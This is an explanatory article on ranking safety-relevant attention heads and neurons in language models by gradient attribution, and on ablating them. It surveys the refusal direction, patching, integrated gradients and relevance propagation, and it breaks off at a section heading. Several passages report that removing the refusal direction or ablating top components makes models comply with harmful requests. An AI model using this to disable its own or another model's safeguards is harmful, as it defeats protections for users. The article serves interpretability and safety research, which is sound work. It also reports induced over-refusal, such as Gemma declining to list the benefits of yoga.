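# Ranking safety-relevant attention heads and neurons by gradient, and what ablating them does

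## Attention heads, neurons, safety scores and ablation

Gradient-based component ranking is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. To apply it to safety, researchers choose a number that tracks whether a language model is about to refuse a harmful request. They compute how strongly that number depends on each *component*, meaning an attention head or an MLP neuron, and rank the components by the result. Then they disable the top-ranked components and check whether the model still refuses.

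The results matter for defending models as well as understanding them. If refusal depends on a handful of components, a developer could protect or strengthen them, but anyone with the model's weights could also disable them. Both would be harder if refusal depended on thousands.

### The residual stream and what writes to it

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which consists of several heads, and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel: each head and each MLP reads from it, performs a computation and adds its output back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues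 (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} h^{l,h}_{\text{attn}}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these determine the next token. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a component can influence any later component.

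An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones and gives each position a weight. It then writes a weighted sum of what it read there:

$$h^{l,h}_{\text{attn}} = A^{l,h}\,(x^{l} W_V^{l,h})\,W_O^{l,h}$$

The weights in $A$ determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. At the end of a prompt, a head can therefore copy information about a dangerous phrase that appeared many words earlier.

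The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Most current models use a gated version called SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among them. It computes

$$s = (xW_{\text{up}}) \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = s\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive inputs through and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. An MLP neuron is one entry of $s$, the hidden activation just before the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, such a neuron has two reading vectors and one output vector, and its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Depending on the prompt, then, the same neuron may add its output vector to the stream or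 subtract it. Silencing it can push the model towards refusal on one request and away from refusal on another.

The models that Li and Subramani compared, all small by current standards, contain between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, but only 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Papers also define "neuron" differently. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a row of a weight matrix, including rows in the attention block, so its counts are not comparable with counts of MLP neurons.

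### Refusal as the measured behaviour

Developers fine-tune chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Nearly all studies of safety components measure refusal. Refusals are convenient to detect because a given model tends to open them with a few stock phrases, which a program can recognise.

Refusal is only part of safe behaviour. A model can answer safely without refusing, for instance by correcting a false claim in the prompt. It can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests alongside refusals of requests that are too vague to answer, that exceed the model's abilities or that treat it as a person. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be useless, so careful studies also report over-refusal,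 which is the refusal of harmless requests.

### The refusal direction

Most of this work starts from an experiment by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they tested whether a single feature of the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They had first looked for a circuit of heads and neurons but found only rough outlines of one, as they recount in their forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

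For each model they recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

This difference of means is the refusal direction. Each layer and position yields a candidate, and Arditi and colleagues kept one per model. Using a separate set of prompts, they chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most, among those that also induced refusal when added and barely changed behaviour on harmless prompts when removed.

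They removed the direction by subtracting from every residual stream vector $x$ its component along $r$, giving $x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. They did this at all layers and token positions so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. After the direction was removed, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers.

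The reverse experiment added $r$ to the stream at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation had little effect on general ability, lowering scores on several standard benchmarks by less than one per cent on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where safety training plausibly shapes a model's answers.

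Removing the direction worked better in some settings than in others. On HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests, the removal led Llama-2 7B to comply 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), but only 22.6% of the time with it, so some of the model's capacity to refuse survived. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues call the result more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and they leave open whether the direction represents refusal, "harm" or "danger".

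*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used removal and addition again as sanity checks on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Later studies, including work by Joad and colleagues, found more than one such direction, so the 2024 result is best read as a starting point.

### Two kinds of safety score

A gradient needs a number to differentiate. A representation-level safety score comes from the hidden states. The simplest is the projection of the stream onto the refusal direction, at a chosen layer $l$ and position $i$:

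$$S_{\text{rep}}(x) = \hat r^{\top} x_i^{(l)}$$

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the cosine between the two vectors instead, which ignores the length of the stream vector. Another option is a linear probe, $w^{\top}x_i^{(l)} + b$, whose weights $w$ are trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

An output-level safety score comes from the next-token logits at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced any text. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, call the sum $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and take its log-odds, $\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$. Eswar and colleagues also bring in the tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". With $\mathcal{R}$ for the refusal-opening tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ for the compliance-opening ones and $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$, the score in their algorithm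 is

$$S_{\text{out}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_t(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x)$$

(Their running text gives a variant with the largest logit of each set in place of the average.)

The ranking depends on the choice of score. A representation-level score read at layer $l$ doesn't depend on anything after layer $l$, so later components score zero even if they matter for turning the signal into words. It is also not entirely clear whether a projection measures harmfulness or refusal, since *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that extracted a separate direction for each. An output-level score covers the whole network, but it also gives high scores to components that only favour a particular opening word. Arditi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by excluding directions from the last layers, where removing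 a direction might only stop the model from producing tokens such as "I".

### Zero, mean and patching ablation

An attribution score is a prediction about what a component does. Researchers test it by ablating the component, which means overwriting its output and running the model again. The replacement value determines what the ablation removes.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and can take the model well outside its normal range of activations, where the output becomes noisy. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a set of prompts. Patching ablation, also known as resample ablation, inserts the component's value from another prompt. Both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. Suppose a head signals both that the text is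 English and that the request is harmful. Zeroing its output deletes both signals, whereas replacing it with the value from a harmless English prompt deletes only the signal about harm. Mean and patching ablation can still give different results because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation inserts an average activation, while patching ablation inserts real activations and averages their effects.

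Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching answer different questions. A researcher can copy a component's value from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one, and if refusal breaks, the component was necessary for it. If the researcher instead copies the value from the harmful prompt into the harmless run and the model now refuses, the component is sufficient for refusal. A component can have either property without the other.

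An invented example shows how they can differ. Two heads feed a refusal score, which is the sum of their contributions minus 3, and the model refuses whenever the score is positive. Each head contributes 4 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless prompts.

| Run | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, untouched | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 | refuses |
| Harmless prompt, untouched | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | complies |
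| Harmless prompt, one head patched from harmful | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, one head patched from harmless | 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, one head zeroed | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | refuses |
| Harmful prompt, both heads patched from harmless | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | complies |

Either head is sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the general point for an idealised network whose components add up independently. Patching a component shifts the score in proportion to the difference between its values on the two prompts, while deleting it shifts the score in proportion to its value on the current prompt, and neither quantity limits the other. Khemais constructs pairs of prompts on which patching any single component flips the decision, but deleting any single component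 does not.

This model leaves out self-repair, in which later components of a real network often compensate for part of what an ablation removes. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation measured in *The Hydra Effect* at about 70% of the missing contribution. A component can therefore look unimportant in an ablation test even though the intact model relies on it.

### Judging the outcome

The final test of an ablation is the text the model writes. Joad and colleagues define the refusal rate as the fraction of harmful prompts the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate as the fraction of benign prompts it refuses. Rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly. For example, Joad and colleagues mix the prompts in their test set so that the unmodified model scores exactly 50% on both rates.

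Researchers need a way to decide which answers count as refusals. String matching, which takes the least compute, searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A classifier is a model trained to label answers; Joad and colleagues used one called WildGuard. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to written instructions.

String matching makes errors in both directions. Arditi and colleagues, who paired it with the harm classifier Llama Guard 2, give an example of each. A modified Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explains why it is not, in an answer with no refusal phrase and no harmful content. A modified Qwen 72B opens with a refusal and then supplies harmful material. Eswar and colleagues point out a circularity in their own design. They selected weight rows by their effect on refusal-opening tokens, then used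 a classifier sensitive to the same phrasing, so a model that had learned only to open like a refusal would pass. They think this is unlikely because the effect carried over to 45 harm categories absent from the selection data, but they say the definitive check would be a judge less tied to fixed templates.

Ablation experiments also need a random control, because damage of any kind can alter refusal. In one test, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows of Llama-3.1-8B that favoured compliance, to make the model refuse more. Its refusal rate on hateful requests rose from 0.488 to 0.814. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer instead lowered the original rate to an average of 0.274. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) similarly reports that random interventions made the smallest model more compliant, though they left larger models' refusals intact.

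A layer-matched control ablates as many random components in each layer as the ranked set contains in that layer. When ablating the ranked set succeeds, this control tests whether the ranking found the right components or only the right layers. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity also includes a random control, but it matches the number and type of components, not their layers. They subtract the model's accuracy after ablation of the ranked set from its accuracy under the control, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. The same formula works with refusal rates.

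### The question in dispute

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the whole residual stream, and so from the output of every component at once. Their experiment doesn't show how many components write to that direction, since four heads or forty thousand neurons could produce the same sum. Eswar and colleagues list widely differing accounts, which trace refusal to one direction, to several independent directions, or to a single MLP neuron that is sufficient by itself.

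Researchers test how refusal depends on individual components by scoring attention heads and neurons, removing the few that rank highest and counting the refusals. Some groups see refusal collapse, while others remove the top components in their own rankings and see almost no change. They disagree about whether refusal depends on a small set of heads or neurons, or whether so many components contribute that the rest can sustain it after the highest-ranked are removed.

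## How gradients of a safety score rank heads and neurons

Researchers could rank components by ablating each one in turn and measuring the change in a safety score, but each test takes a separate run of the model. Neurons require many more tests because each has a different activation at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. With gradients, researchers can estimate the change in the score for all of them from one backward pass.

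### From the score to a gradient

The projection score is $S = \hat r^{\top} h$, where $h$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token position $i$. A forward pass on a harmful prompt computes $S$ and the output of every head and neuron. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of $S$ with respect to each of those outputs.

It starts at layer $l$, where the derivative with respect to the stream is $\hat r$ at position $i$ and zero at every other position, and moves back one block at a time. A block turns its input $x$ into $x + f(x)$, so the gradient before the block is

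$$g_{\text{before}} = g_{\text{after}} + J_f^{\top}\, g_{\text{after}}$$

The Jacobian $J_f$ holds the derivative of each coordinate of the block's output with respect to each coordinate of its input. The term $g_{\text{after}}$ comes from the part of the stream that bypasses the block, and the term with $J_f$ comes from the block's computation. In an attention block, $J_f$ also links token positions, so earlier tokens get gradients too.

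In most models a head adds its output directly to the stream, so the gradient of $S$ with respect to that output is $g$ at that point. All heads in a layer therefore share one gradient vector at a given token, and their scores differ only because they add different vectors. A neuron with activation $s_j$ adds $s_j w_j$ to the stream, where $w_j$ is its row of $W_{\text{down}}$, so the gradient of $S$ with respect to $s_j$ is the single number $w_j^{\top} g$.

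Writing $a$ for a head's output or a neuron's activation, there are two common attribution scores:

$$A_{\text{act}} = a^{\top}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}, \qquad A_{\text{diff}} = \left(a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Both come from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives there. If an intervention changes $a$ by $\delta$, then

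$$S(a+\delta) = S(a) + \delta^{\top}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Keeping only the first-order term gives a straight-line estimate. Zero ablation sets $\delta = -a$, and the predicted loss in $S$ is $A_{\text{act}}$. Patching in the value from a harmless prompt sets $\delta = a_{\text{harmless}} - a_{\text{harmful}}$, and the predicted loss is $A_{\text{diff}}$. This second estimate is attribution patching. Replacing $a$ by its average $\bar a$ sets $\delta = \bar a - a$, which gives the corresponding estimate for mean ablation with the same gradient.

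Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error from the omitted terms to the one containing $H$, and find that the curvature arises mainly in the layers after the component, not in the component itself. They use this term to define a reliability score, $\tilde R = |\delta^{\top}H\delta| \,/\, (2|\hat\Delta|)$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the first-order estimate. A value near zero suggests the estimate is sound, while a value near one means the error may be as large as the estimate.

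Taking the difference between two prompts requires them to line up token by token, which ordinary harmful and harmless requests rarely do. The formatting tokens after the instruction do line up, because they are the same in every prompt.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied attribution patching to refusal with an output-level score, the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by three different methods and compared the results on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they patched whole layers, kept the five with the largest effects, and used gradients to score the heads and MLP blocks inside them. Then they patched the MLP blocks and the five highest-scoring heads to measure their actual effects. They used the gradient only as a filter,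 and they warn that a component with a positive attribution score can have a negative effect when patched.

### Direct contribution and total effect

Because the stream is a sum, the score splits exactly into parts. If $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ writes at position $i$, then, leaving out bias terms,

$$S = \hat r^{\top} x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{c} \hat r^{\top} o_c$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the stream before the first layer and the sum runs over all components that write to the stream before the point where $S$ is read. The term $\hat r^{\top} o_c$ is the direct contribution of $c$. Computing it takes a forward pass and a projection, with no gradient at all.

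A component's total effect is the change in $S$ when its output changes and the network recomputes everything downstream. The gradient at position $i$ is $\hat r$ plus terms from later blocks, so multiplying it by $o_c$ gives the direct contribution plus an estimate of the effect through those blocks. At every other position the direct contribution is zero, and any effect must pass through an attention head that carries information to position $i$.

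Suppose one head marks a phrase in the middle of the prompt as dangerous, and a later head copies the mark to the last token and writes it along the refusal direction $\hat r$. Refusal depends on both heads, but projection gives a high score only to the later one. A gradient can give high scores to both. Projection can also overrate a component that writes strongly along $\hat r$ if later components cancel what it wrote, because its direct contribution is large but its total effect is small.

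Kramár and colleagues point out that such cancellation also makes gradient estimates sensitive to small errors. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1 and the component drops far down the ranking. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A cancellation that depends on one layer then no longer hides the component.

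Many papers on "safety heads" and "safety neurons" use no gradients. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) multiplies each neuron's activation during the response by its output vector, projects the result onto the refusal direction, and labels neurons with large positive values as safety neurons. It applies the same direction to the outputs of heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) splits the attention output into one vector per head and uses the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Other papers rank heads by ablation. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), the Ships score of Zhou and colleagues measures how much a model's refusal behaviour weakens when a head is removed. The heads with large projections can differ from the heads whose ablation has a large total effect, even if both lists are correct.

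### Two neurons and a ceiling

An invented example shows what a gradient leaves out. Suppose two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$ feed a refusal score

$$S = 0.5a + 0.5b + \min(a+b,\, 2)$$

The last term represents a later component that responds to $a + b$ but cannot exceed 2. With $a = b = 2$, the score is 4. The sum is well above the ceiling, so a small change in either neuron leaves the last term unchanged, and the gradient with respect to each neuron is only 0.5. Gradient times activation gives each neuron a score of 1.

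Ablating either neuron alone lowers $S$ by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts, because the remaining neuron keeps the last term at its maximum. Ablating both lowers $S$ by 4, but adding their two gradient scores predicts a loss of only 2. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a few components exactly and use the errors found there to correct the other estimates. They caution that even with their method, accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect of changing many together.

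The estimate for a single neuron can also fail. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ the score is again 4, and the gradient predicts a loss of 1.5 for removing $a$. The true loss is 2.5, because $b$ alone brings the sum to only 1, below the ceiling. The second-order term $\tilde R$ would not help, because the function is made of linear pieces that meet at a corner, so its second derivatives at this point are zero and $\tilde R$ is too. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes a smooth function, which is reasonable for softmax and SiLU, but a smooth function with a sharp enough bend far from the starting point can cause similar errors.

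| | $a$ when $a=b=2$ | $b$ when $a=b=2$ | $a$ when $a=3,\ b=1$ | $b$ when $a=3,\ b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| True loss, removed alone | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, both moving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

### Integrated gradients and edge scores

A function saturates when it flattens out around the current activation. Its gradient there gives little information about how the function reached its current value, and can even be zero for an input that matters. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example $F = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $F$ rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero.

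Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\tilde a$ to the actual value:

$$\text{IG}_k = (a_k-\tilde a_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\tilde a + \alpha(a-\tilde a)\big)}{\partial a_k}\,d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the list of all the values that change, and $k$ indexes them. The attributions add up to $S(a) - S(\tilde a)$, a property called completeness. In the example with $a=b=2$ and a baseline of zero, the sum of the two activations along the path is $4\alpha$. This sum is below the ceiling for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1.5, and above it for the second half, where the gradient is 0.5. The average gradient is 1, so each neuron scores 2, and the total of 4 matches the drop in $S$ from ablating both.

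The result depends on which variables change along the path. If only $a$ changes while $b$ stays fixed, integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 1 when $a=b=2$ and 2.5 when $a=3$ and $b=1$. Completeness guarantees that these scores equal the exact losses from removing $a$ alone. Varying one component at a time is therefore an inefficient way to rank whole components, since one forward pass with the component ablated measures the same quantity. Zhang and Wang estimate that separate paths for every head, with ten steps each, would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on a model with 8 billion parameters.

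Moving everything together is much cheaper. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of two prompts in steps and run the whole model on each blend. Every component shifts at once, and each backward pass yields gradients for all of them. Their method scores edges, meaning connections from one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. The simpler version, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses one gradient. In terms of a safety score,

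$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{harmful}} - u_{\text{harmless}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial v}$$

where the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. Adding up the scores of all edges that leave $u$ gives back the attribution-patching score of $u$, so edge scores show how a component's estimated effect divides among its receivers. The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, replaces the single derivative by an average over $m$ blends:

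$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{harmful}} - u_{\text{harmless}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial v}$$

with $e$ and $e'$ the embeddings of the harmful and the harmless prompt. Hanna and colleagues found five steps enough. An alternative that blends the outputs of components instead of the input embeddings performed about as well in their comparison, but its cost grows with the depth of the model.

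Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used EAP-IG with ten steps to trace how adding a refusal direction to the residual stream changes a model's output. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Because the steered and unsteered runs used the same text, they interpolated between the hidden states with and without the added direction, rather than between two prompts. Their score was the logit difference between the most likely next token with steering and the most likely one without it. They summed each edge's attribution over token positions and averaged it over the response positions where those two tokens differed.

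Most of the highest-scoring edges led into MLP blocks, the final output or the values of attention heads, which determine what a head copies. Almost none led into the queries or keys, which determine where a head attends. When Cheng and colleagues kept all attention weights as they were without steering, the effect of steering fell by only 8.83%. Ranking components instead of edges would not have distinguished effects through a head's queries and keys from effects through its values.

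### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with a different backward rule. It starts with the score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. The rule is meant to make the shares at every layer add up to the score. LRP was first used to score pixels in image classification, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads.

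Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought it into patching. Their score keeps the form of attribution patching but puts a propagation coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient:

$$A_{\text{RelP}} = (a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}})^{\top}\rho$$

A program obtains $\rho$ from an ordinary backward pass by treating selected quantities as constants. Each rule deals with a case in which gradient times input fails to add up:

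- **Normalisation.** Doubling the input of a normalisation layer leaves its output nearly unchanged, so gradient times input sums to about zero and the relevance vanishes. The rule holds the divisor constant.
- **Activation functions.** The rule treats SiLU as multiplication by a fixed factor, the ratio of output to input.
- **Gates.** For a product $uv$, gradient times input assigns $uv$ to $u$ and $uv$ again to $v$, twice the true total. The rule gives each factor half.
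- **Attention.** The rule holds the attention weights constant, so relevance flows only through the values that a head copies.

We can treat the ceiling in the two-neuron example like an activation function. At $a=b=2$, the last term has input 4 and output 2, so its fixed factor is $2/4 = 0.5$. Each neuron then gets $2 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 2$, the same as with integrated gradients, but this takes only one backward pass.

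Under the attention rule, a component that only changes which positions a later head attends to receives no relevance through that head. AttnLRP, a variant described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), addresses this by passing half of the relevance to the attention weights and on to the queries and keys, but total relevance is then no longer conserved at the softmax. Jafari and colleagues report that their scores agree more closely with measured patching effects than plain gradients do.

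The methods differ widely in cost:

| Method | Passes per prompt or pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 1 forward |
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, EAP, RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| GradDrop | 1 further backward per layer |
| EAP-IG | $m$ backward in place of 1 |
| Second-order correction | 2 backward per corrected component |
| Exact ablation or patching | 1 forward per component |

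### The refusal gradient in Gemma

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a forum post by Lee, Breck and Arditi, reports a small study of what feeds into the refusal direction. They picture refusal in three stages: early layers assess the request, middle layers represent the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into words. The study examines the first stage.

In Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model from Google, the score is the projection of the residual stream onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt template. The gradient of this score with respect to the residual stream at layer 5, taken at every token of the prompt, is called the refusal gradient.

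The study ranks features of a sparse autoencoder, not heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. For a feature with direction $d_f$, the ranking score was

$$\sum_{p} d_f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p^{(5)}}$$

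summed over all prompt tokens $p$. Many heads and neurons can write to the same feature, so a high score doesn't identify the components responsible.

Three hand-written prompts were harmless but close to the border of what Gemma would refuse. They asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to have a client transfer payment for a service. Gemma answered all three. The top features for the hugging prompt concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those with the most negative scores concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures. The top features for the experiment prompt included death and infectious disease, and those for the payment prompt included scams and concealment.

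To test the ranking, they added some of the top features to the residual stream at layer 5, on the prompt tokens only. The model refused and gave reasons that matched the added feature. For instance, it objected to work on a "potentially dangerous pathogen" when they added the infectious-disease feature. Randomly chosen features changed the refusal score less.

These results show that the features are sufficient to cause refusal, in the same sense as patching from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. They do not show that Gemma uses the same features when it refuses a harmful request. The ranking score includes the gradient but not the feature's activation, so a feature can rank first even if it is inactive on the prompt. An earlier score by Batson and colleagues at Anthropic, which Lee, Breck and Arditi cite as related work, multiplies the gradient by the activation. One reader of the post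 added that refusal seems to be determined before the model generates its reasons, which makes the stated reasons weak evidence about the cause.

The paper lists further limits. The choice of layer 5 was arbitrary, the hand-written prompts are not representative, and summing over tokens may hide which words mattered. According to the paper, the method would probably also work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the score may be saturated there.

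### Choices that alter a ranking

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same model and obtain different lists if they read $S$ at different layers. The choice of layer $l$ excludes every later component and also affects what the scores mean. Heads and neurons just before layer $l$ affect $S$ almost entirely directly. Components many layers earlier affect it through a long chain of nonlinear computations, so the linear estimate of their effect can be further off.

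The ranking depends on the token where the safety score is measured, because only information that has reached that token can affect the score. It also depends on how components are counted across tokens. Kramár and colleagues treat a head or neuron at each token as a separate item, whereas many studies sum over tokens to get one score per component. In a sum, a head that raises the safety score at one word and lowers it at another can end up near zero.

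The gradient also depends on which run it is computed on. Kramár and colleagues use the prompt that shows the behaviour. Li and Subramani use the contrasting prompt, because they want to estimate the effect of patching activations into that run. In the two-neuron example, suppose the harmful prompt gives $a=b=2$ and the harmless one gives $a=b=0.5$. The gradient from the harmful run gives $a$ a score of $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, which is exactly the loss from patching the harmless value of $a$ into the harmful run. The gradient from the harmless run gives $a$ a score of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, but the true gain from patching in the other direction is 1.75, because the last term reaches its ceiling before $a$ reaches 2.

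The sign of a score matters because some components work against refusal. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score, since a list of the largest positive scores would leave out parts of the mechanism that lower the measured behaviour. This is sensible for describing a circuit but can mislead in an ablation test. Removing a component with a large negative score should strengthen refusal, so ablating the top of an absolute ranking mixes opposing effects and may barely change the refusal rate.

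Averaging over prompts causes the same problem. A gated neuron that adds 2 to the score on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, but an average absolute effect of 2. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging so that opposite effects don't cancel. The ranking also depends on which prompts are used. Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompt pairs 1,000 times and compared each new ranking of measured patching effects with the original. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.93 for a Gemma-2-9B trained on written-out safety reasoning and 0.39 for one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many components in the second model had similar effects, so small differences between prompt sets changed their order.

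Normalisation can change the ranking even when the direction stays the same. With the cosine in place of the projection, the gradient at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\frac{\hat r^{\top}h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{\hat r - \cos\theta\;\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length one and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $\hat r$. A component that writes along $h$ itself, and so only lengthens the stream, has a direct score of zero under the cosine, although it can have a large one under the projection. The stream also tends to grow from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide each layer's refusal direction by the average length of the stream there before they compare layers. On a single prompt, dividing $S$ by a constant leaves the order unchanged. Across prompts or layers, the divisor decides how much weight each one gets.

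Saturation depends partly on how a researcher defines the score. If $S$ is the probability of refusal $P$, every gradient contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. The prompts that the model refuses most firmly therefore contribute least to a ranking averaged over prompts. Using the log-odds of refusal as the score removes this factor, but saturation inside the network remains. For example, when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in its query hardly alter the attention weights, while a full patch might redirect its attention completely. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them, which takes less than two extra forward passes.

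Borderline prompts like those of Lee, Breck and Arditi avoid much of the problem, because the score can still move in either direction. But the ranking then reflects how the model treats ambiguous requests, while most ablation studies count refusals of clearly harmful ones.

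## The case that a few attention heads carry refusal

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so refusal may rely on a few of them to detect harmful content in the prompt and pass that information to the last token, where the model begins its answer. If so, disabling those heads should make refusal fail even if every neuron is intact.

### Six heads in Llama-2

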